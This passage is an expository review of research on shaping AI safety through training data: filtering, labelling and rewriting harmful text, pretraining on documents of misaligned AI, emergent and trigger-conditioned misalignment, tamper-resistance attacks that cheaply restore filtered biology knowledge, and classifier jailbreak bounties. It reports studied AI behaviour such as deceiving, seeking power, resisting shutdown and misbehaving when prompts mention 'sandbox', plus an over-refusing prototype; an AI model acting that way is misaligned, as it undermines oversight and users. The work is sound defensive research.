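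### Labels and commentary

Li and colleagues added the 4chan posts unaltered. A developer can also attach a warning label to harmful text, or replace it with a passage that explains what is wrong with it. People who say that models should "see" harmful material often don't distinguish between these methods, although they expose a model to quite different text. If a developer replaces the harmful text, the model may never train on the original.

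In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained and compared several versions of a language model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for danger from 0 to 5, and another language model rewrote passages scoring 1 to 3 in an educational style. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. Passages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. These dialogues were also rewritten as moral lessons.

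All of the models then had the same safety training, after which they refused nearly every harmful request. Even harmless fine-tuning tends to make models refuse less often, so Maini and colleagues next fine-tuned these models on mathematics problems and measured how many harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All of the original text | 38.8% |
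| Only text scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' view that a model can be trained on too little harmful text. But adding the original harmful text improved safety by only 5 points. Most of the improvement came from the refusals and moral lessons, which directly train the behaviour that the test measures. Because Maini and colleagues added each kind of data to the ones before it, we can't tell from their figures how well refusals would have worked without the rewritten passages.

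Labelling harmful text as well brought the rate down to 8.4%. During pretraining, the researchers scattered a special warning tag through the unsafe passages. When the finished model wrote an answer, software drafted several continuations at each step, discarded the half most likely to lead to the tag, and kept the most probable of the rest. Teaching the tag only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. The model still trains on harmful text with this method, and the tag lets developers use what it learned to filter its answers.

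*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which involved five of the same researchers, compared adding the rewritten text and refusals from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Before any post-training, the model trained only on safe text was again the least safe. Starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest base models with ordinary text generation, but starting at the outset was best when the software used the warning tags to choose its words.

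Sam and colleagues also found that introducing safety data earlier made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart in the models' activations, especially with the tags. Li and colleagues sought a similar separation by adding more raw abusive text, whereas here it came from labels and commentary. Yet the models with the cleanest separation were not the safest under ordinary generation. The separation seems to help mainly when a later procedure uses it. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, which makes the comparison slightly harder to interpret, though Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer.

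### Teaching the model to check its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, criticise the warning tags for appearing at random places, sometimes before the harmful words they refer to. They propose a method called safety reflection instead. They cut each training document into passages of about 100 words and had a small classifier label each one "safe" or "unsafe", with the type of harm. They put the label after the passage and added a signal to stop writing if it was unsafe. A model trained on these documents learns to label what it has just written and to stop if the label is "unsafe".

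The first test of the idea used MedSafetyWorld, an invented world of drugs and their effects. Models may learn that a certain drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but the models must refuse to help someone who asks for a drug that causes heart failure. Filtering deleted every training sentence that went from a harmful effect to the drug that causes it, but kept the sentences that went from a drug to its effect.

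The filtered model could still infer the deleted answers. Harmful requests succeeded 30.6% of the time when attackers wrote the first word of its reply, and 43.2% of the time after it was fine-tuned on harmless data. Deleting every mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. With safety reflection, the rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy was 75%.

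Rewriting had a success rate of 43% in this world, compared with 62% for filtering, although it had helped in Maini and colleagues' work. The rewritten sentences described the harm as dangerous, but presumably still linked it to the right drug. Commentary can teach a model to discuss lynching without endorsing it, but it doesn't remove dangerous facts from the text. The case for removing text is stronger when the danger lies in a model's knowledge rather than its propensity to misbehave, as with the text on biological hazards that O'Brien and colleagues removed in the Deep Ignorance experiments of 2025.

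Li, Tang and colleagues also pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real web text. The model caught 91.22% of unsafe responses when they used reflections in both pretraining and post-training, compared with 80.35% when they used them only in post-training. The share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct fell slightly, from 97.75% to 94.89%. The web text had already been filtered for quality and safety, so most of the labels were presumably "safe". The benefit came from labelling text that a cautious developer would keep anyway, without adding material like 4chan posts.

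How well safety reflection worked also depended on who controlled the model. Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that attackers could fine-tune it only through the developer's own service, where the developer could add some safety examples to their data and prompt the model to begin with a reflection. With those protections, 7% of harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with over 75% for the model from *Safety Pretraining*. Without them, the rate was 79.5%, and even fine-tuning on harmless examples raised it from zero to 20.75%. Safety reflection may protect a model that a company hosts, but these results give little reason to rely on it in one that anybody can download.

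### Bad examples of AI behaviour

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim on larger models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They studied text about misaligned AI systems, which deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. A model may learn from such text how an AI is supposed to act, just as it may learn from 4chan how people talk, although the text isn't harmful in the way that hate speech is.

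The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For others, they added machine-written documents in which an AI takes either a misaligned or an aligned action. They then gave every model the same post-training and counted how often each chose the misaligned option in 2,671 two-option scenarios. For the post-trained results in the table, they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

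| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples only near the end | 67% | 42% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 9% |

The third row is what Li, Chen and colleagues would predict. A model trained on misaligned examples throughout base-model training behaved worse than the ordinary model at first, but better after the same post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added misaligned examples only in the last tenth or so of base-model training, the model was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training, even though it had trained on about a tenth as many.

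That pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because Tice and colleagues could do only one run of each kind. The model trained with bad examples throughout also began to improve before post-training, while they were still adding misaligned documents at the same rate, and they have no clear explanation for this.

Aligned examples worked better, reducing misaligned choices to 9%, and to 6% on a second set of questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. Many of the aligned examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so they include both the bad idea and a reason to reject it. Training on them lowered the model's scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 4 points. These results give a developer who wants a better-behaved model little reason to add thousands of bad examples and hope that post-training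 undoes their effect.

Removing discussion of AI also helped, although removing unsafe text had made the models in *Safety Pretraining* slightly less safe. The two results come from different tests. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, which may take some familiarity with harm. Choosing what an AI would do in a scenario requires less of that familiarity, and a model may just imitate whatever examples it has seen.

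### When harmful examples spread

Harmful examples can do much more damage during fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with security holes, can start misbehaving on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Good pretraining does not seem to prevent fine-tuning on harmful advice from causing broader misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and none of the four kinds of pretraining consistently protected them. The model trained on aligned examples had behaved by far the best before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, it called for absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

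These results may be consistent with the 4chan experiment. In pretraining, 4chan posts are one kind of writing among many, and the model learns to predict them in the contexts where they appear. In this kind of fine-tuning, every example shows the assistant giving a harmful answer, and the simplest explanation that fits these examples may be that the assistant is malicious. If so, whether harmful text is presented as the assistant's own answers matters as much as how much of it there is.

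Inoculation prompting is meant to change that lesson. Developers add an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to each bad example. For insecure code, the instruction might describe the model as writing insecure code but being otherwise helpful and harmless. They fine-tune the model on these examples, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answer, training should change the model's behaviour less when the instruction is absent. This can be useful when flawed data also teaches something developers want the model to learn.

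According to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), inoculation prompting reduces emergent misalignment, and Tice and colleagues count it among the best defences. But the bad behaviour can return when the training instruction appears again in a prompt, or when a user writes something similar.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how tests can miss this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, a looser form of inoculation in which the requests vary instead of repeating one fixed instruction. The models looked well behaved in standard tests, but they misbehaved noticeably when a question mentioned an educational purpose, as the training examples had. GPT-4o hardly did so, giving misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under the educational prompt.

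Moving inoculation to an earlier stage of training has not stopped ordinary words from triggering bad behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained with an invented word that marks a setting in which bad behaviour is expected. With a normal prompt, the misalignment rate was 0.21 on the kind of question used in training and 0.17 on other kinds. Prompts that mentioned a quarantine raised those rates to 0.51 and 0.37, "simulation" raised them to 0.43 and 0.33, and "sandbox" to 0.38 and 0.27. None of these prompts contained the invented word. Programmers often mention sandboxes and simulations, so an ordinary user could trigger the behaviour without meaning to.

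## Keeping dangerous knowledge and images out of training

Labels, steering and preference training all leave harmful text in the training data and control what the model does with it afterwards. Those controls often fail once someone else has the model's weights. The strongest technical argument for avoidance is that a model cannot easily output what it never learned, so an attacker who removes its safeguards gains little harmful knowledge.

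This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, and the developer can neither screen requests to those copies nor withdraw them. Safeguards added after pretraining have done badly on such models, probably because they hide an ability without removing it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites later tests in which the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

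### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues tried removing the knowledge before training. They studied biological weapons but used proxy knowledge, meaning facts about related biology and laboratory techniques that are fairly harmless on their own.

The filtering started with a list of key terms that a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted from 24,453 documents on proxy subjects. Software then searched all the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining collection, went straight into training. In the full pipeline, the rest went to a small classifier trained to distinguish proxy material from ordinary biology, and the developer deleted only what it flagged. The word search is crude, but it leaves the slower classifier less than a tenth of the data to process. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training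 the model did.

The strong filter omitted the classifier and deleted every document that the word list flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage, which used more instructional and specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage only, where it removed 4.96%. The classifier cleared almost half of what the word list had flagged there, which suggests that the strong filter deletes a lot of harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to missing something. They have not shown whose writing or what other material was lost with those documents, though earlier audits found that filters removed minority speech.

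The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on the original data. They measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing should score 25%, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

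On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology. But the models were fairly weak. The team trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the public WMDP-Bio test, and did not train any of the models to act as chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

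### Putting the knowledge back

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to restore a capability that developers removed from a model. To measure it, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the proxy documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did the same to models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards alone.

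The contrast was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the models learned nothing about biological threats from the articles, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Businesses often fine-tune open models on their own documents, so a safeguard that fails after ordinary fine-tuning is of little use.

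In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is still a small obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand for little more money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. Obtaining that text may cost more than the computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only proxy knowledge. Compiling dangerous material would take more expertise, though O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody knows how good the material would have to be for an attack to work.

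To fill the gap left by filtering, the team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy documents with errors and added these false versions to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the proxy tests. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing made the models better at guessing.

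### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use a document about a subject it never learned, however well it resists tampering. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A user could paste in such a document, and a model connected to a search engine could find one.

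Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupted the processing of biological text regardless of where the text came from. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the text they were given contained the answer. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection across the attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the document.

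How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a paper can also read it without a model's help. This is a fair reply when a single abstract contains the answer. It is weaker when the useful information is scattered across papers that a beginner could not follow, since people often use language models to collect and explain such material.

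The lead author, O'Brien, has since sounded less confident about filtering alone. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution, and expects that even aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He thinks that developers of open models need ways to stop a model from reasoning about the filtered material when a user supplies it, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

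The same limit can help a company that keeps its weights private. It could leave hazardous biology out of the model, store it in a separate database and connect the two only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers.

### Deleting tokens instead of documents

Dropping whole documents discards harmless text when only a sentence or two is dangerous. It can also miss short dangerous passages in documents that look harmless overall, and models can learn from even short passages. GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on.

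In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They aimed to make the models bad at medicine but keep them good at related subjects such as biology. A classifier scored every token using the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security.

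They then treated the medical tokens in one of two ways. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text, so the model can use them as context for the words that follow, but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal doesn't train the model to predict them either, and it also replaces each token with a blank marker, which hides more from the model but makes sentences harder to read.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering at many filter strengths on models with 521 million weights. When both methods reduced medical ability equally, token filtering reduced biology ability less. They also trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. To predict medical text as badly as the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train that model. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods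 worked better as the models grew.

The 7,000-fold figure measures how badly the models predict medical text. The method directly interferes with that prediction, so the figure probably overstates the practical difference. But other tests also showed a large effect. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while doing only slightly worse in biology. When asked about common health problems, a filtered model might state that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

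The figure also doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much effort. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers until the models matched an unfiltered one. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one whose medical knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining, but the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering, although the two experiments used different subjects, filters and post-training safeguards.

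Token filtering seems to avoid one drawback of keeping a model ignorant. A developer who removes a subject from a model still wants it to refuse questions about that subject, and the experiments with 4chan and rewritten web text suggested that exposure to harmful material can make this easier to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

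### Results from commercial developers

Controlled experiments of this kind are rare outside companies because pretraining is expensive. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic could easily run them. She said these firms keep their pretraining secret, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

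Two companies have published studies of keeping harmful material out of training, and the results point in different directions. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the rest. This cut the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, leaving two-thirds of it, while their useful abilities stayed intact.

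OpenAI reduced the amount of biological data used to train gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs similarly on general tests but was trained without that reduction. The researchers expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology, but found that its performance was "not off trend". They take this as a hopeful sign that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. But the finding also casts some doubt on whether results from small models carry over to commercial ones. The filter may have left too much in, or a strong model may be able to infer much of what was removed from the general biology that remains. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the data.

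### A genome model trained without certain viruses

Developers of biological models have used data filtering as a main safeguard. Evo 2 is an open model that learns to predict the next letter of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), it was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs from across the living world. The developers deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, which include humans and other animals, plants and fungi.

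BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when users prompted it for the viruses excluded from its training data. This suggests that the exclusion worked for the model as released, but the test doesn't cover retrained versions, and anyone can retrain an open model.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether retraining could undo the exclusion. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some of the missing viruses and measured how well it predicted others they had held back. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted close relatives of the viruses it had been fine-tuned on about as well as harmless DNA. With more distant relatives, it improved only a little in one test and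 not significantly in the other. Excluding a broad group of viruses therefore gives more protection than excluding a single species, which achieves very little.

The researchers also tested how well the model ranked the effects of mutations. After longer fine-tuning, its average rank correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. That approached the score of a protein model trained without the exclusion, although both scores are low. Simple classifiers could also extract relevant information from Evo 2's activations before any fine-tuning, so the model had apparently learned something about the excluded viruses from the rest of its training data.

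None of this shows how much the exclusion removed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made such a comparison for protein models by training ESM-2-type models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins.

The loss was largely confined to viral proteins, and it grew with the size of the model. Between the smallest and the largest models, the rank correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. But most of the loss on viral proteins came from one family of viruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best, so the average is a poor guide to how the filter affects any other family.

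Restoring the lost performance was cheap: for the largest model, it took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding the missing sequences because most of them are in public databases. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that the difficulty of obtaining good data would hold attackers back, but there is little such difficulty in this field. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest also controlling access to the models or the data. They trained each model only once, and their tests measure prediction, which is only indirect evidence of the ability to cause harm.

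### Unsafe images

An image generator needs only the ability to draw something harmful to produce it, not a set of facts. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested how far that ability depends on unsafe training images. They started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, mostly made by other image generators. An automatic safety classifier flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. They then trained the same 1.2-billion-weight generator on versions of the collection with different unsafe shares, adding duplicates of the unsafe pictures to raise the share above 1.2%.

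Each model drew 10,000 pictures. Nine-tenths of the prompts sought unsafe content, such as violence, nudity or self-harm, and the rest were harmless.

| Unsafe share of training images | Share of outputs judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The first few unsafe images in every hundred raise a model's rate of unsafe outputs the most. Cutting the unsafe share of the training images from 1.2% to zero lowered that rate by 4 points, while cutting it from 9.6% to 5% lowered the rate by less than one. A developer with a badly contaminated collection would therefore gain little from a filter that catches half of the unsafe images. The share of unsafe images also mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of only a million, the rate of unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

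All of this difference came from the prompts meant to produce unsafe content. On harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe pictures, so an ordinary user would notice no difference. Filtering also did not measurably reduce picture quality. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, the fully filtered model scored 28.1 and the model trained on the original collection scored 27.9. Such scores would probably not reveal the kind of loss OpenAI found with DALL·E 2, when filtering made women rarer in the data.

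The 16.6% at the top of the table is more surprising, because it comes from a model whose training images had all passed the safety classifier. The classifier might have missed some unsafe pictures, so the researchers built a stricter collection of pictures that had all passed four different classifiers. The rate fell only to 13.6%. When they used real web photographs instead of machine-made pictures, the rate rose to 23.1%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can combine safe elements into unsafe pictures. For example, a model that has learned to draw kitchen knives and people has much of what it needs to draw a stabbing.

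Changing the text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers for the generator, helped more than stricter filtering. The rate on filtered data fell to 9.6% with an encoder that other researchers had trained to suppress unsafe meanings.

Later fine-tuning reduced the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers judged safe. The unsafe rate of the fully filtered model rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%, while the other models trained on about 8 million images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. The filtered model remained the safest, but its lead over the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The researchers think the extra training made the models better at generating images in general, including those requested in unsafe prompts. In Deep Ignorance, by contrast, harmless fine-tuning restored none of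 the missing biology knowledge.

These percentages depend on the classifier. The unsafe rate of the fully filtered model ranged from about 9% to 19% across the four classifiers, though the rate rose with contamination according to all four.

### Why filtering may work better for knowledge

The success of Deep Ignorance seems to contradict the findings that models trained on toxic or unsafe text were sometimes easier to make safe. O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would reconcile them, which is that filtering can remove knowledge but works less well on propensities. Knowledge here means precise facts that a model learns from a small number of documents, and propensities are tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A model can be abusive without any exact information, because insults consist of common words that appear in thousands of harmless training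 documents. It is much less likely to work out a laboratory protocol from such documents.

They have some direct evidence for the second half. They attacked models from *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini and colleagues, and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving than the unfiltered ones. The filtered versions also produced harmful answers when a prompt contained several examples of such answers.

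Rathi and Radford suggest a mechanism consistent with this. To refuse medical questions, a model trained without medical tokens only has to distinguish the kind of text it was trained on from the kind it wasn't. A model trained without toxic text has a harder task, because nearly all the words in toxic text also appear in its training data, so it has to distinguish how they are being used. Consistent with this explanation, their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

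The image results show a similar division. Unsafe training pictures strongly affected how often the generator produced nudity and sexual content, which it has to learn to draw, but had no consistent effect on hateful or self-harm images, where much depends on what a scene means. This pattern fits O'Brien's hypothesis, although Friedrich and colleagues were not testing it and the ability to draw nudity isn't quite knowledge in his sense.

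The division also seems to have exceptions. Filtering reduces toxicity in a model that nobody attacks or retrains, as Welbl and colleagues found with C4. And deleting a fact doesn't always keep a model from learning it. In the invented medical world of MedSafetyWorld, a model could reconstruct deleted answers from related sentences that the filter had kept, and gpt-oss may have done something similar with biology. Filtering knowledge probably works best when the facts are hard to infer from anything else, so it could become less effective as models get better at inference. Rathi and Radford, and Maiwald and colleagues, found filtering more effective in larger models, but their largest had 3 billion weights and were not made to reason at length.

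O'Brien and colleagues call their explanation speculation, and it rests on comparing experiments that used different models, filters and attacks. A proper test would remove hazardous biology and abusive text separately from the same collection, train models on each version and attack them all in the same way. Until someone does that, it makes little sense to leave weapons research in a training set because of the 4chan experiment, or to expect much from deleting insults because of Deep Ignorance.

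### What it takes to build the filter

A developer has to find some dangerous material before filtering it out. O'Brien and colleagues needed the 24,453 proxy documents to write their word list, and they trained their classifier on 198,184 documents, some of which experts had labelled. They then reused the proxy documents as the text for their fine-tuning attacks. Documents that show a filter what to remove can also help restore that knowledge to a model, so whoever builds the filter has to guard its training data. They also have to guard the documents it removes, because the filter has separated the hazardous ones from hundreds of millions of others. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed.

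Automation can reduce how much of this material people have to read. Rathi and Radford got their token labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate patterns. Other models described the patterns and picked out about 600 related to medicine. Software then marked the tokens that set off those patterns, and the researchers used the marked text to train a small classifier to run on the whole collection. The labels were noisy, which made filtering less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but it would also delete more harmless text.

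This method works only if some model has already learned the subject. The patterns came from Gemma 2, a Google model that had learned plenty of medicine, and O'Brien's word list came from Llama 3.3, which had learned enough biology to write it. A developer who wants to use this method to keep weapons knowledge out of a public model would need access to another model that has that knowledge, and would have to keep that other model secure.

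## Generating harmful examples to build and test defences

Developers who lack enough harmful examples of the right kind to train a filter can have a language model write them. They also use generated examples to train the safety classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations, and to test classifiers that are already running. This is probably the best practical case for generating harmful content, because developers can measure how much the defence improves.

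### How the loop works

A developer first specifies what counts as harmful and what doesn't. For chemical weapons, the rule might forbid help with buying restricted chemicals but allow an explanation of what bleach does. A model then writes examples of both kinds to train a classifier. The most useful harmless examples closely resemble harmful ones. If every training example that mentions chlorine is dangerous, the classifier may learn to flag any mention of chlorine, much as toxicity classifiers learned to flag the word "gay".

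People or other models label the examples, and the developer trains a classifier on them. The developer then tests the classifier on new examples and counts both the harmful ones it missed and the harmless ones it flagged. Both counts matter because a classifier could avoid missing any harmful examples by flagging everything. The developer can then generate more examples like the ones the classifier got wrong, retrain it and test it again. Red teaming also supplies training data, because each successful attack is an example that the classifier should have caught.

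### Where collected examples fall short

Researchers have often collected abuse by searching social media for offensive words, which mostly finds abuse that contains those words. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) compared ten earlier collections. In two large sets of Twitter posts, only 26% and 30% contained no swearword or slur, so a detector trained on them has few examples of politely worded hate to learn from. The share without such words is much higher in other collections (97% in one set of 22,584 tweets), so the shortage depends partly on how researchers search.

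A detector trained on collected posts can also learn to mistake mentions of minorities for toxicity, the same error that skews data filters. In SocialBiasFrames, a collection of social media posts, for example, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are toxic.

Real examples of some harms are too rare to collect. Few people ask a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, and a company can't wait for enough of these requests before it builds a defence. Collected examples also go out of date. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* points out that fixed test sets miss abuse about new issues, and that models may have seen public test posts during pretraining, which would inflate their scores.

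### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen and colleagues tried to fix these problems by having GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, write 274,186 statements about 13 groups. The groups included Black, Muslim and Native American people, women, and people with physical disabilities. For each group, about half of the statements were meant to be toxic and half harmless, so that a detector could not use a mention of the group to predict whether a statement was toxic.

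The researchers started with a few real sentences about each group, taking harmless ones from news articles and blogs and hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. They showed these to GPT-3, read the similar sentences it wrote, and added the best ones to their examples. For about 5% of the final statements, a toxicity classifier influenced GPT-3's choice of words, to produce harder cases. Only 1.8% of all the statements contained a swearword or slur.

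Three people rated the harmfulness of each of 792 AI-generated statements on a scale from 1 to 5. For 90.5% of the statements, most raters thought a person had written them. Raters found the statements about equally harmful whether they imagined a human or an AI had written them, so generating such text seems to add to the amount of harmful content.

The ratings also show that many of ToxiGen's labels are wrong. The researchers labelled a statement toxic if they had prompted GPT-3 with toxic examples to get it, and nobody labelled the whole collection by hand. When raters checked statements from 125 prompts, they agreed with 95.2% of the harmless labels but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. For statements generated using the classifier, they agreed with 40.3% of the toxic labels. A detector trained on ToxiGen may therefore learn to flag some fairly innocent sentences.

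Even so, training on ToxiGen improved two existing detectors. The table gives their AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen toxic statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Test collection | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
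| ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The detectors improved by 0.05 to 0.19 on the first three collections, which contain human-written text, and by 0.36 and 0.39 on ToxiGen's own statements. The average gain on human-written text was between a sixth and a third of the gain on generated text, depending on the detector. A developer who had tested only on generated statements would have thought the problem nearly solved, but on human-written text the better detector still ranked a harmless post above a toxic one about a third of the time.

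Other researchers use ToxiGen to test platforms. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) describes an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch using 20,000 hateful and 20,000 harmless ToxiGen statements. The auditors kept only statements for which a classifier strongly agreed with the original label. This removed many mislabelled statements, but also hateful ones that fool classifiers, so the test was probably easier than ToxiGen as a whole.

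### Classifiers trained from a list of rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses generated examples to defend against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed. For chemical weapons, the model may explain school chemistry and list common medicines, but it may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals.

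A model that has no training in refusing harmful requests writes questions under each rule, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translate and reword these examples in many ways so that the classifiers don't depend on particular phrasing. They also have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones to add to the training data. They include ordinary harmless conversations from contractors, not customers, to reduce false alarms. When the threat changes, they can edit the rules and generate a new training set without looking for real cases.

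The first system used two classifiers. One checked what the user typed, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and stopped the model if the score got too high.

An early prototype was very secure but unusable. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a single method for getting answers to ten weapons questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody found a method that got answers to all ten questions even half as full as an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

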